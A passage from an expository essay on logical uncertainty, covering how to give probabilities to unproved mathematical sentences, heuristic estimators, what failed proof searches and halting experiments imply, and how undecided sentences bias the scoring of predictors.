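As a result, logically equivalent sentences can have different probabilities. Suppose four descriptions are left, each with weight 1/4. Sentence X covers the first two and sentence Y covers only the first. If the second description contains a contradiction that the refuter hasn't found, X and Y are equivalent, but X gets 1/2 and Y gets 1/4. When the refuter finds the contradiction with a larger budget, the three remaining descriptions get 1/3 each, so X and Y both get 1/3. Huang accepts the temporary mismatch because giving equivalent sentences equal probabilities from the start would require a prover that already recognised them as equivalent.

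The list of descriptions is enormous even at depth 2, the depth of a sentence as simple as "Every individual has a smaller one." Still with only "<", there are 512 possible kinds of individual at this depth, because an individual can relate to itself in two ways and there are 2^8 ways to specify which of eight relations to some other individual occur. A description states which kinds exist, so there are 2^512 descriptions, or about 10^154. Huang presents the scheme as a thought experiment and suggests shortening the list by treating some properties as indistinguishable, though this sacrifices completeness.

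Equal weights also bring back the problem with lists. Half of the 512 kinds are smaller than themselves. Before any descriptions are refuted, "something is smaller than itself" fails in only one description in 2^256, so its probability jumps from 1/2 at depth 1 to almost 1 at depth 2. Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, arranges the descriptions in a tree, with each deeper description under exactly one shallower description. A reasoner can then divide each description's weight among the descriptions under it, which keeps the probability at 1/2. It still has to choose the weights at the top, and those weights have to reflect anything it knows about frequencies.

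### Frequencies and the choice of class

Number theorists usually start from frequencies. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime. Near 10^100 this is one in 230, or 0.43%. If the last digit is odd, the probability doubles to 0.87%, because all primes this large are odd. If the digits also don't add up to a multiple of 3, it rises to 1.3%, and if the last digit isn't a 5, to 1.6%. These checks take almost no computation. A computer can fully test a number of this size in a moment, so the estimate is useful mainly for much longer numbers, where the same arithmetic applies.

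The method requires a class of sentences and the share of them that are true, but every sentence belongs to many classes. A narrower class seems better because it uses more of what we know about the sentence. But the narrowest class contains only the sentence itself, so the share is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and we couldn't determine which.

A good rule for choosing a class has to weigh how closely the class fits the sentence against how many settled cases it contains, and a program might learn to do this from experience. For "3↑^3 3 begins with a 1", the narrowest class whose frequency we know might be the numbers 3↑^n 3. Both settled cases in that class are negative, so it gives a probability of 0, and few people would bet at those odds. The wider class of powers of 3 gives 0.301.

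MacFie evaluates functions that answer a whole set of questions rather than single answers, because the best program for one sentence just has the right truth value stored in it. He puts a probability distribution over the questions that are likely to come up. Among the functions that run within a fixed resource bound, the best has the lowest average score under that distribution.

On questions of the form "is this far digit of π a 7?", a function that always answers 1/2 scores 0.25. If about a tenth of the answers are yes, a function that always answers 1/10 scores 0.01 on nine questions out of ten and 0.81 on the other, for an average of 0.09. When a function can't tell some questions apart within its budget, its best answer to all of them is the share whose answer is yes. So once the set of questions is fixed, the budget determines the reference class. With more time, the function can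 make finer distinctions and use narrower classes.

Somebody still has to choose the set and the distribution, and MacFie concedes that this makes the probabilities partly subjective. Goldbach's conjecture might count as one of the famous open problems of number theory, or as one of the general claims that have survived a very long computer check, and the proportion of true sentences may be quite different in the two sets. He also leaves the search for the best function to an analyst with unlimited resources. The function is fast to run by definition, but finding it may be much harder than answering any one of the questions.

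The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true "with probability larger than 0.99999". MacFie suggests that such a result would be useful only if different mathematicians arrived at the same number. He adds that uncertainty accumulates when results build on one another. If a proof relies on 100 independent lemmas, each with probability 0.99, the chance that all are true is only about 37%.

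### Presuming independence

The frequency of one kind of event is often not enough to give a sentence a probability. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many. We know how often x is prime and how often x + 2 is prime, but not how often both are. Christiano and colleagues fill such gaps with the *presumption of independence*, which means multiplying the probabilities of two events when we know of no connection between them. For x near N, this gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)^2 that x and x + 2 are both prime. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 2012 post by the mathematician Terence Tao as perhaps the closest earlier statement of the idea.

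Maximum entropy also makes unrelated events independent, but this estimate starts from the structure of one question, so it doesn't require a list of other sentences. It can also be corrected. For example, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other effects lower that chance, and together the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected formula predicts 1.6 pairs, and there are four. If pairs were distributed at random, four or more would appear about 7% of the time, so the excess is not very surprising.

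Ignoring a dependence between sentences causes larger errors than chance does. One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only consecutive numbers that are both prime. Yet the same method of multiplying probabilities, which treats the primality of x and x + 1 as independent, predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1.

Fermat's last theorem provides a subtler case. It states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Christiano and colleagues treat "x is a sum of two n-th powers" and "x is an n-th power" as independent, and get these chances that a solution exists:

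| Exponent | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| n = 3 | 100% |
| n = 4 | 2.8% |
| n = 5 | 0.14% |
| n = 6 and above, together | 0.005% |

For n = 4, they then correct for a small case they have checked, for multiples of smaller solutions, for the uneven spacing of the powers, and for remainders after division by 5. These corrections move the estimate to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2% in turn. For n = 3, the first estimate is completely wrong. It predicts about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The estimate misses an algebraic identity that turns one solution into another. Careful analysis shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so without small solutions there are none at all, and the probability that a solution exists drops from 1 to 0.

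The same reasoning gives a better prediction than Euler's for a similar equation. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solutions. The heuristic predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

These probabilities account for chance but not for the risk that someone has overlooked a connection. An estimate of 100% is therefore not a safe betting price in MacFie's sense. Christiano and colleagues consider an estimator that reserves some probability for structure nobody has noticed, but they give no rule for how much to reserve.

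They are nevertheless optimistic that such connections can be found. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses a related idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there ought to be an explanation, even if nobody could turn it into a proof. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 seem slightly more common than those leaving remainder 1. Mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation, but Christiano and colleagues believe this took many decades, so someone betting in 1860 couldn't have used it.

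Sentences about all numbers need particular care. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes*, a forum post that its author later marked as wrong, treats "for any x, x + 1 > x" as infinitely many independent claims joined by "and". A commenter objected that if each unchecked claim has a fixed probability below 1, such as 0.999, the product of these probabilities is 0, however many claims we have already checked. The product stays above 0 only if the probabilities approach 1 fast enough.

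Gödel's example is the claim that the digits of π between the n-th and the n²-th are never all zeros. The philosopher George Boolos asked how far we would have to check before the probability of this claim exceeded 0.999. If we treat the digits as independent, checking up to n = 2 is enough. The stretch for n = 3 has at least five digits, so the chance that they are all zeros is at most 1 in 100,000, and the later stretches add almost nothing to that chance.

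### Combining arguments

To turn this practice into a definite method, Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a sentence and a set of arguments and returns a best guess based on them. Like a proof checker, it relies on someone else to find the arguments, but it always returns a number, which a proof checker does not.

Estimating a probability from good arguments can be vastly faster than doing the full computation. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Trying every 256-bit input to see whether any produces all zeros would take 2^256 runs. If we treat the outputs as independent and random, the chance that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

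When two arguments give different estimates, the estimator merges them instead of choosing one. One example in the 2022 paper estimates the total weight of all round trips that visit every point once in a network of points joined by weighted arrows. A crude estimate uses only the average weight of an arrow. One improvement accounts for the arrows leaving each point, and another for the arrows arriving. If we presume that the two corrections are independent, we can apply both. If the crude estimate is 100 and the improved ones are 50 and 300, the merged estimate is 100 × 0.5 × 3 = 150. When a few arrows carry most of the weight, however, the merged estimate can be worse than the crude one, because selecting the same heavy arrow twice means both leaving one point twice and arriving at another twice, so the corrections aren't independent. A further argument that accounts for these repeats can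 correct the estimate.

The paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have and reports that no estimator is known to have them all. One is that an irrelevant argument should leave the estimate unchanged. Maximum entropy lacks this property if we regard the proof of "C implies A" as irrelevant to A.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no digits computed, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proving that the second is 4 returns it to 90. The true sum is 78, but nobody could have foreseen the direction of the changes. By contrast, a reasoner who uses maximum entropy and expects a colleague to add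 C to the list can foresee that P(A) will rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

Even modest standards of accuracy can be computationally hard to meet. The 2024 paper requires estimates whose errors, averaged over many problems, are uncorrelated with a few simple predictors. For products of correlated normal variables, computing such an estimate by a linear formula is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. The paper conjectures that dropping the restriction to linear formulas doesn't make the problem easier.

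Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center, where much of this work began, has pursued a narrower goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as beating random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks. The underlying conjecture, stated in *Low probability estimation*, is that an algorithm exploiting a system's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling can. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the conjecture has led to many concrete technical problems and to progress on them. The quantities being estimated are averages over many inputs, which sampling can also estimate. We can't sample the first digit of 3↑^3 3, so a method of this kind can help with a sentence about that digit only after someone has chosen a family of numbers that includes 3↑^3 3.

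## Is an unsuccessful search evidence about the sentence?

Suppose we assign a sentence a probability, perhaps based on how often similar sentences are true, and then run a proof search that stops without settling it. Whether we should change the probability depends on how often such a search misses proofs and how often it misses refutations.

### The update

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 sentences that look alike to us are provable and the other 600 are refutable. A one-minute search misses half of the proofs but only a tenth of the refutations, so it leaves 200 provable sentences and 60 refutable ones undecided. The probability that an undecided sentence is provable is therefore 200/260, or 77%, up from 40% before the search.

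In general, let p be the probability that the sentence is provable and 1 − p the probability that it is refutable. Let S1(t) be the chance that a search of length t misses the proof of a provable sentence, and S0(t) the chance that it misses the refutation of a refutable one. The sentence can be provable and missed, with probability pS1(t), or refutable and missed, with probability (1 − p)S0(t). By Bayes' rule,

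P(provable | undecided at t) = pS1(t) / (pS1(t) + (1 − p)S0(t)).

The failed search multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by S1(t)/S0(t). In the example this ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the odds rise from 2:3 to 10:3.

If S1(t) = S0(t), the ratio is 1 and the failure is not evidence about the sentence. For example, computing a distant digit of π takes the same time whatever the digit is, so if the computation is interrupted, the probability that the digit is a 7 stays at 1/10.

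Independent sentences need a third term. If q is the probability that the sentence is refutable and r the probability that it is independent, with p + q + r = 1, then

P(provable | undecided at t) = pS1(t) / (pS1(t) + qS0(t) + r).

The r is not multiplied by anything because no search settles an independent sentence. Suppose 495 sentences in 1,000 are provable, 495 are refutable and 10 are independent, and a search settles 99% of the first two groups. About five provable sentences, five refutable ones and all ten independent ones remain undecided. The share of independent sentences has risen from 1% of the original set to about 50% of those left, while provable and refutable sentences are still equally common.

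An unsuccessful search can be evidence about truth even when S1(t) = S0(t). If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and checking that number refutes the conjecture. So if the conjecture is independent, it is true. If all 1,000 sentences are of this kind, about 15 of the 20 still undecided are true, compared with 505 of the original 1,000. The effect is reversed for sentences of the form "this program halts", because they are always false when independent.

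### A number that survives trial division

We can work out the update exactly for a random number N near 10^100, which is prime with probability 0.0043. Suppose we divide N by every prime up to 10^6 and find no factor. This search can refute "N is prime" but can't prove it, because N may still have larger factors. The search therefore misses every proof, and S1 = 1.

To find S0, we need to know how many composite numbers survive. By a theorem that Franz Mertens proved in 1874, the share of numbers with no prime factor up to z is about e^(−γ)/ln z, where γ is Euler's constant, 0.577. For z = 10^6 this is 0.561/13.8, or 4.06%. The primes account for 0.43%, which leaves 3.63% for composites. Dividing by the share of all numbers that are composite gives S0 = 0.0363/0.9957 = 0.0365. The formula then gives

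0.0043 × 1 / (0.0043 × 1 + 0.9957 × 0.0365) ≈ 0.11.

So the failed search made N about 25 times as likely to be prime. The earlier checks for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, which raised the probability to 1.6%, are the first three steps of this search. The later steps add much less. The probability is proportional to ln z, so doubling it to 0.21 requires dividing N by all primes up to 10^12, of which there are about 38 billion, compared with 78,498 up to 10^6.

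The approximation fails if the search goes too far. A composite number near 10^100 has a prime factor no larger than about 10^50, so a number of that size with no prime factor up to that point is certainly prime, but Mertens' formula gives it a probability of only 0.89. The formula treats divisibility by different primes as independent, which is inaccurate for primes this large.

### Why the two chances are hard to know

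For most sentences, no theorem like Mertens' gives the values of S1 and S0. There are only finitely many sentences of up to 100 symbols, so some budget is large enough to settle all of them that aren't independent. Beyond that budget, S1 and S0 are exactly 0. But no program can compute such a budget from the length of the sentences, because the halting problem is undecidable.

Proof lengths also depend on the axioms. Gödel showed how to write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in PA with fewer than a googolplex (10^(10^100)) symbols". If PA had such a proof, the sentence would be false and PA could refute it by checking that proof, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. PA can then prove it by checking that no shorter string is a proof of it, but any PA proof of it has at least a googolplex symbols.

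The argument in the last paragraph is a short proof from the axioms of PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A search from PA alone will fail at any realistic budget, while a search with the added axiom could succeed quickly. Gödel's *speed-up theorem* generalises this. For any computable function f, there is a sentence whose shortest proof has length n in the stronger system but is longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

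Harvey Friedman found examples that don't refer to their own proofs. One is the statement that, for some n, every sequence of n trees in which the k-th tree has at most k + 10 points contains a tree that fits inside a later one. This has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, a stronger system than PA. In PA, the length of its shortest proof is at least the value of a tower of exponents containing a thousand 2s.

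The sentences "these axioms yield no contradiction by a proof of length at most m" form a more orderly family of examples. According to *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026), their shortest proofs have at least m^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above 0, and at most a polynomial number in m. Writing m takes only about log m symbols. The sentence for m = 10^30 would fit on a line or two, but if ε were 1/2, its shortest proof would need at least 10^15 symbols. Someone who trusts the axioms should expect a search for that proof to fail, so the failure gives them no reason to doubt the sentence.

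It is also hard to find out whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. The question is decidable because only finitely many strings need to be checked. But an alphabet of 50 symbols gives 50^40, or about 10^68, strings of length 40. A computer that checked 10^18 of them a second would need about 3 × 10^42 years to check them all.

Real provers don't go through all strings, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every sentence. Deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete if n is written in unary, as a row of n marks. A proposed proof is quick to check, and a fast method for finding one would give fast methods for a large class of other search problems. The lower bounds known so far are very weak. In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel claimed that no ordinary computer can decide the question in time that grows more slowly than n. *On Gödel's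 theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proved this bound, which is still far below the 50^n steps of a search through all strings.

### Programs that keep running

The simplest search for the sentence "this program halts" is to run the program and wait. If the program never halts, the search is certain to leave the sentence undecided, however long we wait. Running without halting can therefore only lower the probability that the program will halt, and we can ask how quickly it falls.

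For very small programs, we can count. Zenil (2012), in *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, tabulated when each of the 10,000 Turing machines with two states and two symbols halts, starting from a blank tape. His counts give these shares:

| Steps without halting | Machines still running | Share of these that will halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 34.6% |
| 1 | 8,000 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 7,200 | 9.1% |
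| 3 | 7,040 | 7.0% |
| 4 | 6,984 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 6,622 | 1.2% |
| 6 | 6,544 | 0% |

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay tried to find such a rule for programs of any length. They draw a program at random from those with N bits and separately draw a time from some computable probability distribution. For any k, we can compute a time T after which the distribution's total remaining weight is below 2^(−k). They conclude that a program still running at T will eventually halt with probability below 2^(−k). For the distribution they use as an example, T only has to exceed k plus a constant that depends on the machine. To get below one in a million (k = 20), we would wait 20 steps plus the constant, whatever the length of the program.

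This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. The bound 2^(−k) is the weight that Calude and Stay's distribution gives to late times, and they did not obtain it from the running times of actual programs. Adding a loop that counts to a billion at the start of a program makes the program only slightly longer, but it then runs far past a small T. In an example where Calude and Stay simply count programs, six of the eight 3-bit programs for a small machine halt, two of them within five steps. Four of the six programs still running after five steps will halt, so the share of programs that halt has fallen only from 3/4 to 2/3.

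Calude and Stay defend the assumption partly by arguing that every computable distribution must make very long times rare, so the choice of distribution matters little in the limit. But the longest running time among N-bit programs that halt grows faster than any computable function of N, so a distribution chosen in advance may not match how long programs actually run.

Their other argument is about halting times. If a short program halts at time t, the program provides a short description of t, and most large numbers have no short description. An N-bit program still running after roughly 2^(2N) steps can therefore halt only at one of the rare times that do. This is true, but there are only 2^N programs of N bits, so they have at most 2^N halting times between them. We can't infer from the rarity of these times among all numbers how many of the programs still running will halt.

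Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, show that late halting is not rare in this sense for programming languages that are as concise as any other, give or take a fixed number of bits. In such a language, any algorithm for the halting problem errs on a share of programs that stays above some positive number as the programs get longer. One such algorithm runs each program up to a computable time limit and answers "never halts" if it is still running. This algorithm errs only on programs that halt after the limit, so their share doesn't shrink to zero.

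The proof is by counting. Suppose an algorithm were wrong about only one in 2^d of the programs of up to n bits. Counting its "halts" answers would then give the number of programs that halt, with an error of roughly 2^(n−d), and about n − d bits would be enough to correct it. We could then run all the programs until that many had halted, and we would know that the rest never will. This would let us describe, in far fewer than n bits, a string that no program of up to n bits prints. Since this is impossible, d can't keep growing.

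The choice of programming language matters a lot. Bienvenu and colleagues mention a model of Turing machines whose tape has an end, where simple algorithms can be right about almost every machine because most machines quickly fall off the tape. Calude and Stay point out that one can also design a machine on which a one-bit program tests the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory, and the waiting time for that program would be artificially short.

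Calude and Stay report that, on a more natural machine, the program searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has 3,484 bits. Their threshold of about 2^(2N) steps would exceed 10^2,000 for this program. D'Abramo (2006), in *Asymptotic behavior and halting probability of Turing Machines*, derives a similar rule by assuming that a running time becomes half as likely with each additional binary digit. If a k-bit program halts, then under this assumption it almost certainly does so within 2^(k+51) steps, which for the Goldbach program is still about 10^1,064. D'Abramo concludes that the rule is of little practical use. He also gives a short program that breaks it by counting up to 2^(n+1) − 2, and replies that we can see from the code when this program will halt, so we don't need a probability.

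Analysis of the code can also justify a very short waiting time. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu (2002) ran every program of up to 84 bits on a particular machine for up to 100 instructions. They then proved that the programs still running would never halt. A program's failure to halt within 100 instructions is conclusive here only because of that proof.

### How long provers take

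We can also measure running times for theorem provers. Zenil gave the prover Waldmeister small random axiom systems and formulas, and it settled 97,727 cases. Of these, 89,145 took a single step and the longest took 17. He suggests using such counts to choose a time limit. For example, someone willing to settle only 90% of the formulas could stop after one step.

Zenil's data also show that the chance of success doesn't always fall with time. After eight steps, 2,102 formulas remained undecided, and the prover settled 1,344 of them, or 64%, at the ninth. He counts proofs and refutations together, so we can't tell from the figures whether a formula that stays undecided is more likely to be true.

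A much larger experiment distinguishes them. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao proposed in 2024, set out to determine which simple equations about one operation imply which others. For example, x∗y = y∗x does not imply (x∗y)∗z = x∗(y∗z), because taking the average of two numbers satisfies the first equation but not the second. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, gave the prover Vampire all 22,028,942 implications between 4,694 different equations.

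Janota alternated between two kinds of search. In one, Vampire looks for a finite structure in which the first equation holds and the second fails. In the other, it assumes that the first holds and the second fails, and tries to derive a contradiction. We can subtract his counts after each search to see what was left:

| Last search to fail | Still undecided | Share of these that are true |
|---|---|---|
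| None | 22,028,942 | 37.1% |
| Counterexample search, short limit | 7,916,582 | 99.8% |
| Proof search, short limit | 19,818 | 12.1% |
| Counterexample search, 60 seconds | 3,516 | 68.0% |
| Proof search, 600 seconds | 1,090 | 0% |
| Counterexample search, 600 seconds | 1,062 | 0% |

The short limit is 500 million machine instructions, based on the units given in *The Vampire Diary* (2025), a guide to the Vampire prover. This is probably a fraction of a second, since *Case Study* (2025), a paper on checking Vampire's proofs, equates 20 billion instructions with about seven seconds.

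The first search missed 96.6% of the true implications but only 0.13% of the false ones. The ratio S1/S0 is therefore about 735, which raises the odds of truth from 0.59 to 434. The next search was good at finding proofs, so its failure was evidence in the other direction. The same implication could be 99.8% likely to be true after one failed search and 12% likely after two. (Only 2% of the implications that the first search settled are true, so a predictor that learned from those alone would be badly biased about the rest, a problem that *Benford Test with Gaps*, an Alignment Forum post, also notes.)

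Vampire eventually proved every true implication, so the 1,062 it left undecided are all false. We know this because the project had classified them by other means. Of these, 310 have only infinite counterexamples, which a search through finite structures can't find.

Less predictably, a shorter time limit can also help a prover find a proof sooner. Vampire usually divides the available time among a series of strategies. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that Vampire finds some proofs under a limit of less than 5% of the time it needs without one, partly because it reaches the right strategy sooner. A sentence that is undecided after 60 seconds of a ten-minute search might therefore have a proof that a one-minute search would find.

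Whether a search finds a proof also depends partly on chance. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) compares provers on problems from formal versions of an argument for the existence of God. Over ten runs on the same problems, the prover Leo-II proved one problem only three times and another only twice. On three other problems, where the task is to show that a set of axioms is inconsistent, it succeeded on one within 10 seconds and on all three within 60.

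### From benchmarks to open questions

Success rates vary greatly with the problems. *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification* (2026) reports that the provers E and Vampire, running in parallel on a laptop, proved about 83% of its claims about computer programs within a minute. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026) tested the same provers on much harder theorems, all of which have known proofs, and set a limit of 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). Vampire proved one in 136 seconds, while E needed 14,120. For another, neither found a proof within the limit.

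To use such figures for an open question, we have to decide which problems resemble it, which is the reference class problem again. A failure is substantial evidence that the sentence isn't provable if we expect the prover to succeed 83% of the time on provable sentences, but four hours of failure is very weak evidence if the sentence is more like the hard theorems.

Many benchmarks also supply only one of the two terms in the ratio. The experiment in *Case Study* left out problems known to have no proof. Vampire proved 7,839 of the others in about seven seconds each, which helps us estimate how often it misses a proof but not how it behaves when there is none. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) used a similar limit of 5 to 10 seconds on 17,603 problems. People have usually spent far more effort than that on a question that has been open for decades, so another short failed search adds almost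 no evidence. Zenil, whose formulas had at most four variables, warns against extrapolating from small systems.

The Mertens conjecture shows how weak the evidence from a long search can be. Each whole number has the value +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of them, and 0 if the square of a prime divides it. The conjecture is that for every n above 1, the sum of the values of the numbers from 1 to n is between −√n and √n. Large computations found no counterexample, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, without finding a specific n for which it fails.

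Checking cases could never have proved the conjecture, so S1 was 1. S0 was the chance that the first exception lay beyond the cases checked. Nobody could tell from the computations how large this chance was, and if it was high, even a long run of successes was only weak evidence for the conjecture.

Experts' confidence in a conjecture may also depend more on other evidence than on failed attempts to prove it. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a 1904 claim about three-dimensional shapes. According to Morgan, experts did not agree on whether it was true before William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture did not bear directly on Poincaré's, but it persuaded experts that both were true, years before anyone had a proof.

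## How should undecided sentences count when predictors are scored?

To score a predictor by squared error, we compare its probabilities with the prover's results, counting a proved sentence as 1 and a refuted one as 0. An undecided sentence has no such value, so we must either assign it a value or exclude it. The choice matters because undecided sentences can be much more or much less likely to be true than decided ones.

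### One class under three conventions

Take a class of 1,000 sentences, none of them independent, with 600 true and 400 false. The prover proves 540 of the true ones within its budget but refutes only 120 of the false ones. That leaves 340 undecided, 60 true and 280 false. Suppose the predictor can't tell the sentences apart and gives them all the same probability. The average error is lowest when this probability equals the average of the recorded numbers, which would be 0.60 if we had every verdict.

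Counting undecided sentences as false gives 540/1,000, or 0.54. Counting each as one half gives (540 + 170)/1,000, or 0.71. Leaving them out gives 540/660, or 0.82. Against the truth, a constant forecast f has an average error of 0.24 + (f − 0.6)², so we can compare the error on the record with the real one:

| Undecided sentences | Best constant forecast | Error on the record | Error against the truth |
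|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 0.54 | 0.248 | 0.244 |
| Count as one half | 0.71 | 0.121 | 0.252 |
| Left out | 0.82 | 0.149 | 0.288 |

A predictor that always outputs 1/2 has an error of 0.25, so it beats both the 0.71 and the 0.82 forecasts. Someone who saw only the record would think these two forecasts were much better than 0.54.

Counting undecided sentences as false does well here only because most of them are false. Suppose instead that the prover is good at refutations, and that it proves 180 of the true sentences and refutes 360 of the false ones. The best constant forecast is then 0.18 if undecided sentences count as false, 0.41 if they count as one half, and 0.33 if they are left out. All three forecasts are too low, and counting undecided sentences as false now gives the worst one.

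Leaving undecided sentences out is harmless if the prover proves the same share of true sentences as it refutes of false ones. Counting each as one half is right if half of them are true. Counting them as false is right if none of them are true, which can happen with sentences of the form "this program halts". In Zenil's count of 10,000 small Turing machines, every machine that halts does so within six steps. If we run them all for six steps and count those still running as never halting, we get the correct share of halting machines, 34.6%. Counting each machine still running as one half gives 67%, and leaving them out gives 100%, because running a program can never show that it runs forever.

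Counting undecided sentences as false also makes the forecasts for a sentence and its negation inconsistent. The prover proves the negations of 120 of the 1,000 sentences, so the best constant forecast for a negation is 0.12. A predictor trained this way gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 0.66. It would sell a $1 ticket on each for a total of 66 cents and lose 34 cents, because exactly one of the two tickets pays. Under the other two conventions, the forecasts for a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

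A predictor that can tell easy sentences from hard ones learns something different under each convention. If undecided sentences count as false, it should give a low probability to any sentence whose proof exceeds the budget, even one it has good reason to believe, such as Gödel's sentence that has no PA proof shorter than a googolplex symbols. If undecided sentences count as one half, it should give such a sentence probability 1/2. If we leave them out, its answer doesn't affect its score.

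If we knew how often the prover succeeds, we could correct the counts of proved and refuted sentences. In the original example, it finds 90% of the proofs and 30% of the refutations. Dividing the counts by these rates gives 540/0.9 = 600 true sentences and 120/0.3 = 400 false ones. But we usually learn such rates from a class in which we know whether every sentence is true or false, and the rates may differ for the class we care about.

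All 22 million implications between equations have been decided, so we can check the three conventions against the truth. Janota's first short search was good at finding counterexamples and poor at finding proofs. On its results, the best constant forecast would have been 1.2% if undecided implications counted as false, 19% if they counted as one half, and 2% if they were left out. In fact, 37.1% of the implications are true. His second short search left only 19,818 implications undecided, and all three conventions then give 37.1%.

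The most difficult cases in this class were false. According to *The Equational Theories Project*, the prover Prover9 can derive all the consequences of almost any of the equations within a second. But about two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction, and the hardest took several months to find and formalise. The project's members had hoped to turn the data into a well-calibrated benchmark for provers, but they leave this as an open problem.

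### The same bias in forecasts of ordinary events

Forecasters face the same difficulty. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) considers questions about whether something will happen before a deadline. Such a question can be answered "yes" on any day before the deadline, but "no" only at the deadline. If we score only the questions that already have answers, we include the events that happened early and miss those that are still pending.

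Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. At every date before the last deadline, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low. Lehmann then examined 2,018 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

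His remedy is to keep only the questions whose deadlines have passed, even if this means discarding some known answers. Whether a question is included then doesn't depend on its answer. We can do the same with the digits of π, since we know roughly how long each digit takes to compute. We choose a position, wait until the computation reaches it, and score the predictor on every digit up to that point. Most classes of sentences have no such deadline, because we don't know in advance how long the prover will need.

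Lehmann thinks it is better still to ask for a probability for each period. For a prover, the predictor would give the probability that it proves φ within 1,000 steps, within 2,000, and so on. If the prover hasn't proved φ after 1,000 steps, "not proved" is then the correct answer to the first question rather than a guess about whether φ is true. But a predictor could score well by predicting the prover's speed while knowing little about which sentences are true.

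*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even sorting forecasts by outcome before scoring them creates a bias. If people check forecasts only after an extreme event, forecasters gain by exaggerating the probability of such events. Leaving out undecided sentences similarly rewards a predictor for exaggerating the probability of whichever verdict the prover finds more easily.

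### A target string without gaps

Scott Garrabrant's early work on the Benford test counted undecided sentences as false. In a 2015 post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, he defined a string of bits for a predictor to guess. The n-th bit is 1 if ZFC proves the n-th sentence with a proof of length at most A(n), and 0 otherwise. The bound is A(n) = n↑^n n, so A(1) = 1, A(2) = 4, and A(3) = 3↑^3 3, which is so large that nobody knows its first digit.

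Under this definition, a sentence gets a 0 if it is refutable, if it is independent, or if it is provable but its shortest proof is longer than A(n). The bound is large enough for the sentences in his test, which at that time were "the first digit of A(n) is a 1". Calculating A(n) gives a proof or a refutation whose length should grow like some power of the number of digits in A(n), and for large n this is far less than A(n). But no computable bound is enough for every provable sentence, so some provable sentences elsewhere in the string still get a 0.

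Garrabrant needed a target that a program could compute, because his algorithm learned from the target's early bits. A later post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes how the algorithm steps through the run of the machine that prints the string. Whenever a new bit appears, the algorithm samples candidate programs at random until one matches every bit printed so far. That candidate then predicts bits that the machine is still far from printing.

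Without a limit on proof length, the machine would search forever for a proof or refutation of the first independent sentence and never print any later bits. With the length limit, it can check every string of length up to A(n) and print a 0 if none is a proof. This may take extremely long, even for n = 3, but it ends, and Garrabrant was concerned with asymptotic behavior.

He soon dropped the bound and used a machine with no limit in a further post in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. *Bounded Solomonoff Induction*, from a later series, treats this as the hardest of three settings and scores a predictor only on questions where the machine halts. This excludes only the independent sentences, because every other sentence is eventually proved or refuted and counts equally however long that takes. The predictor can't wait for every result, so it still needs a way to learn from an incomplete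 record.

### Stopping at the first undecided sentence

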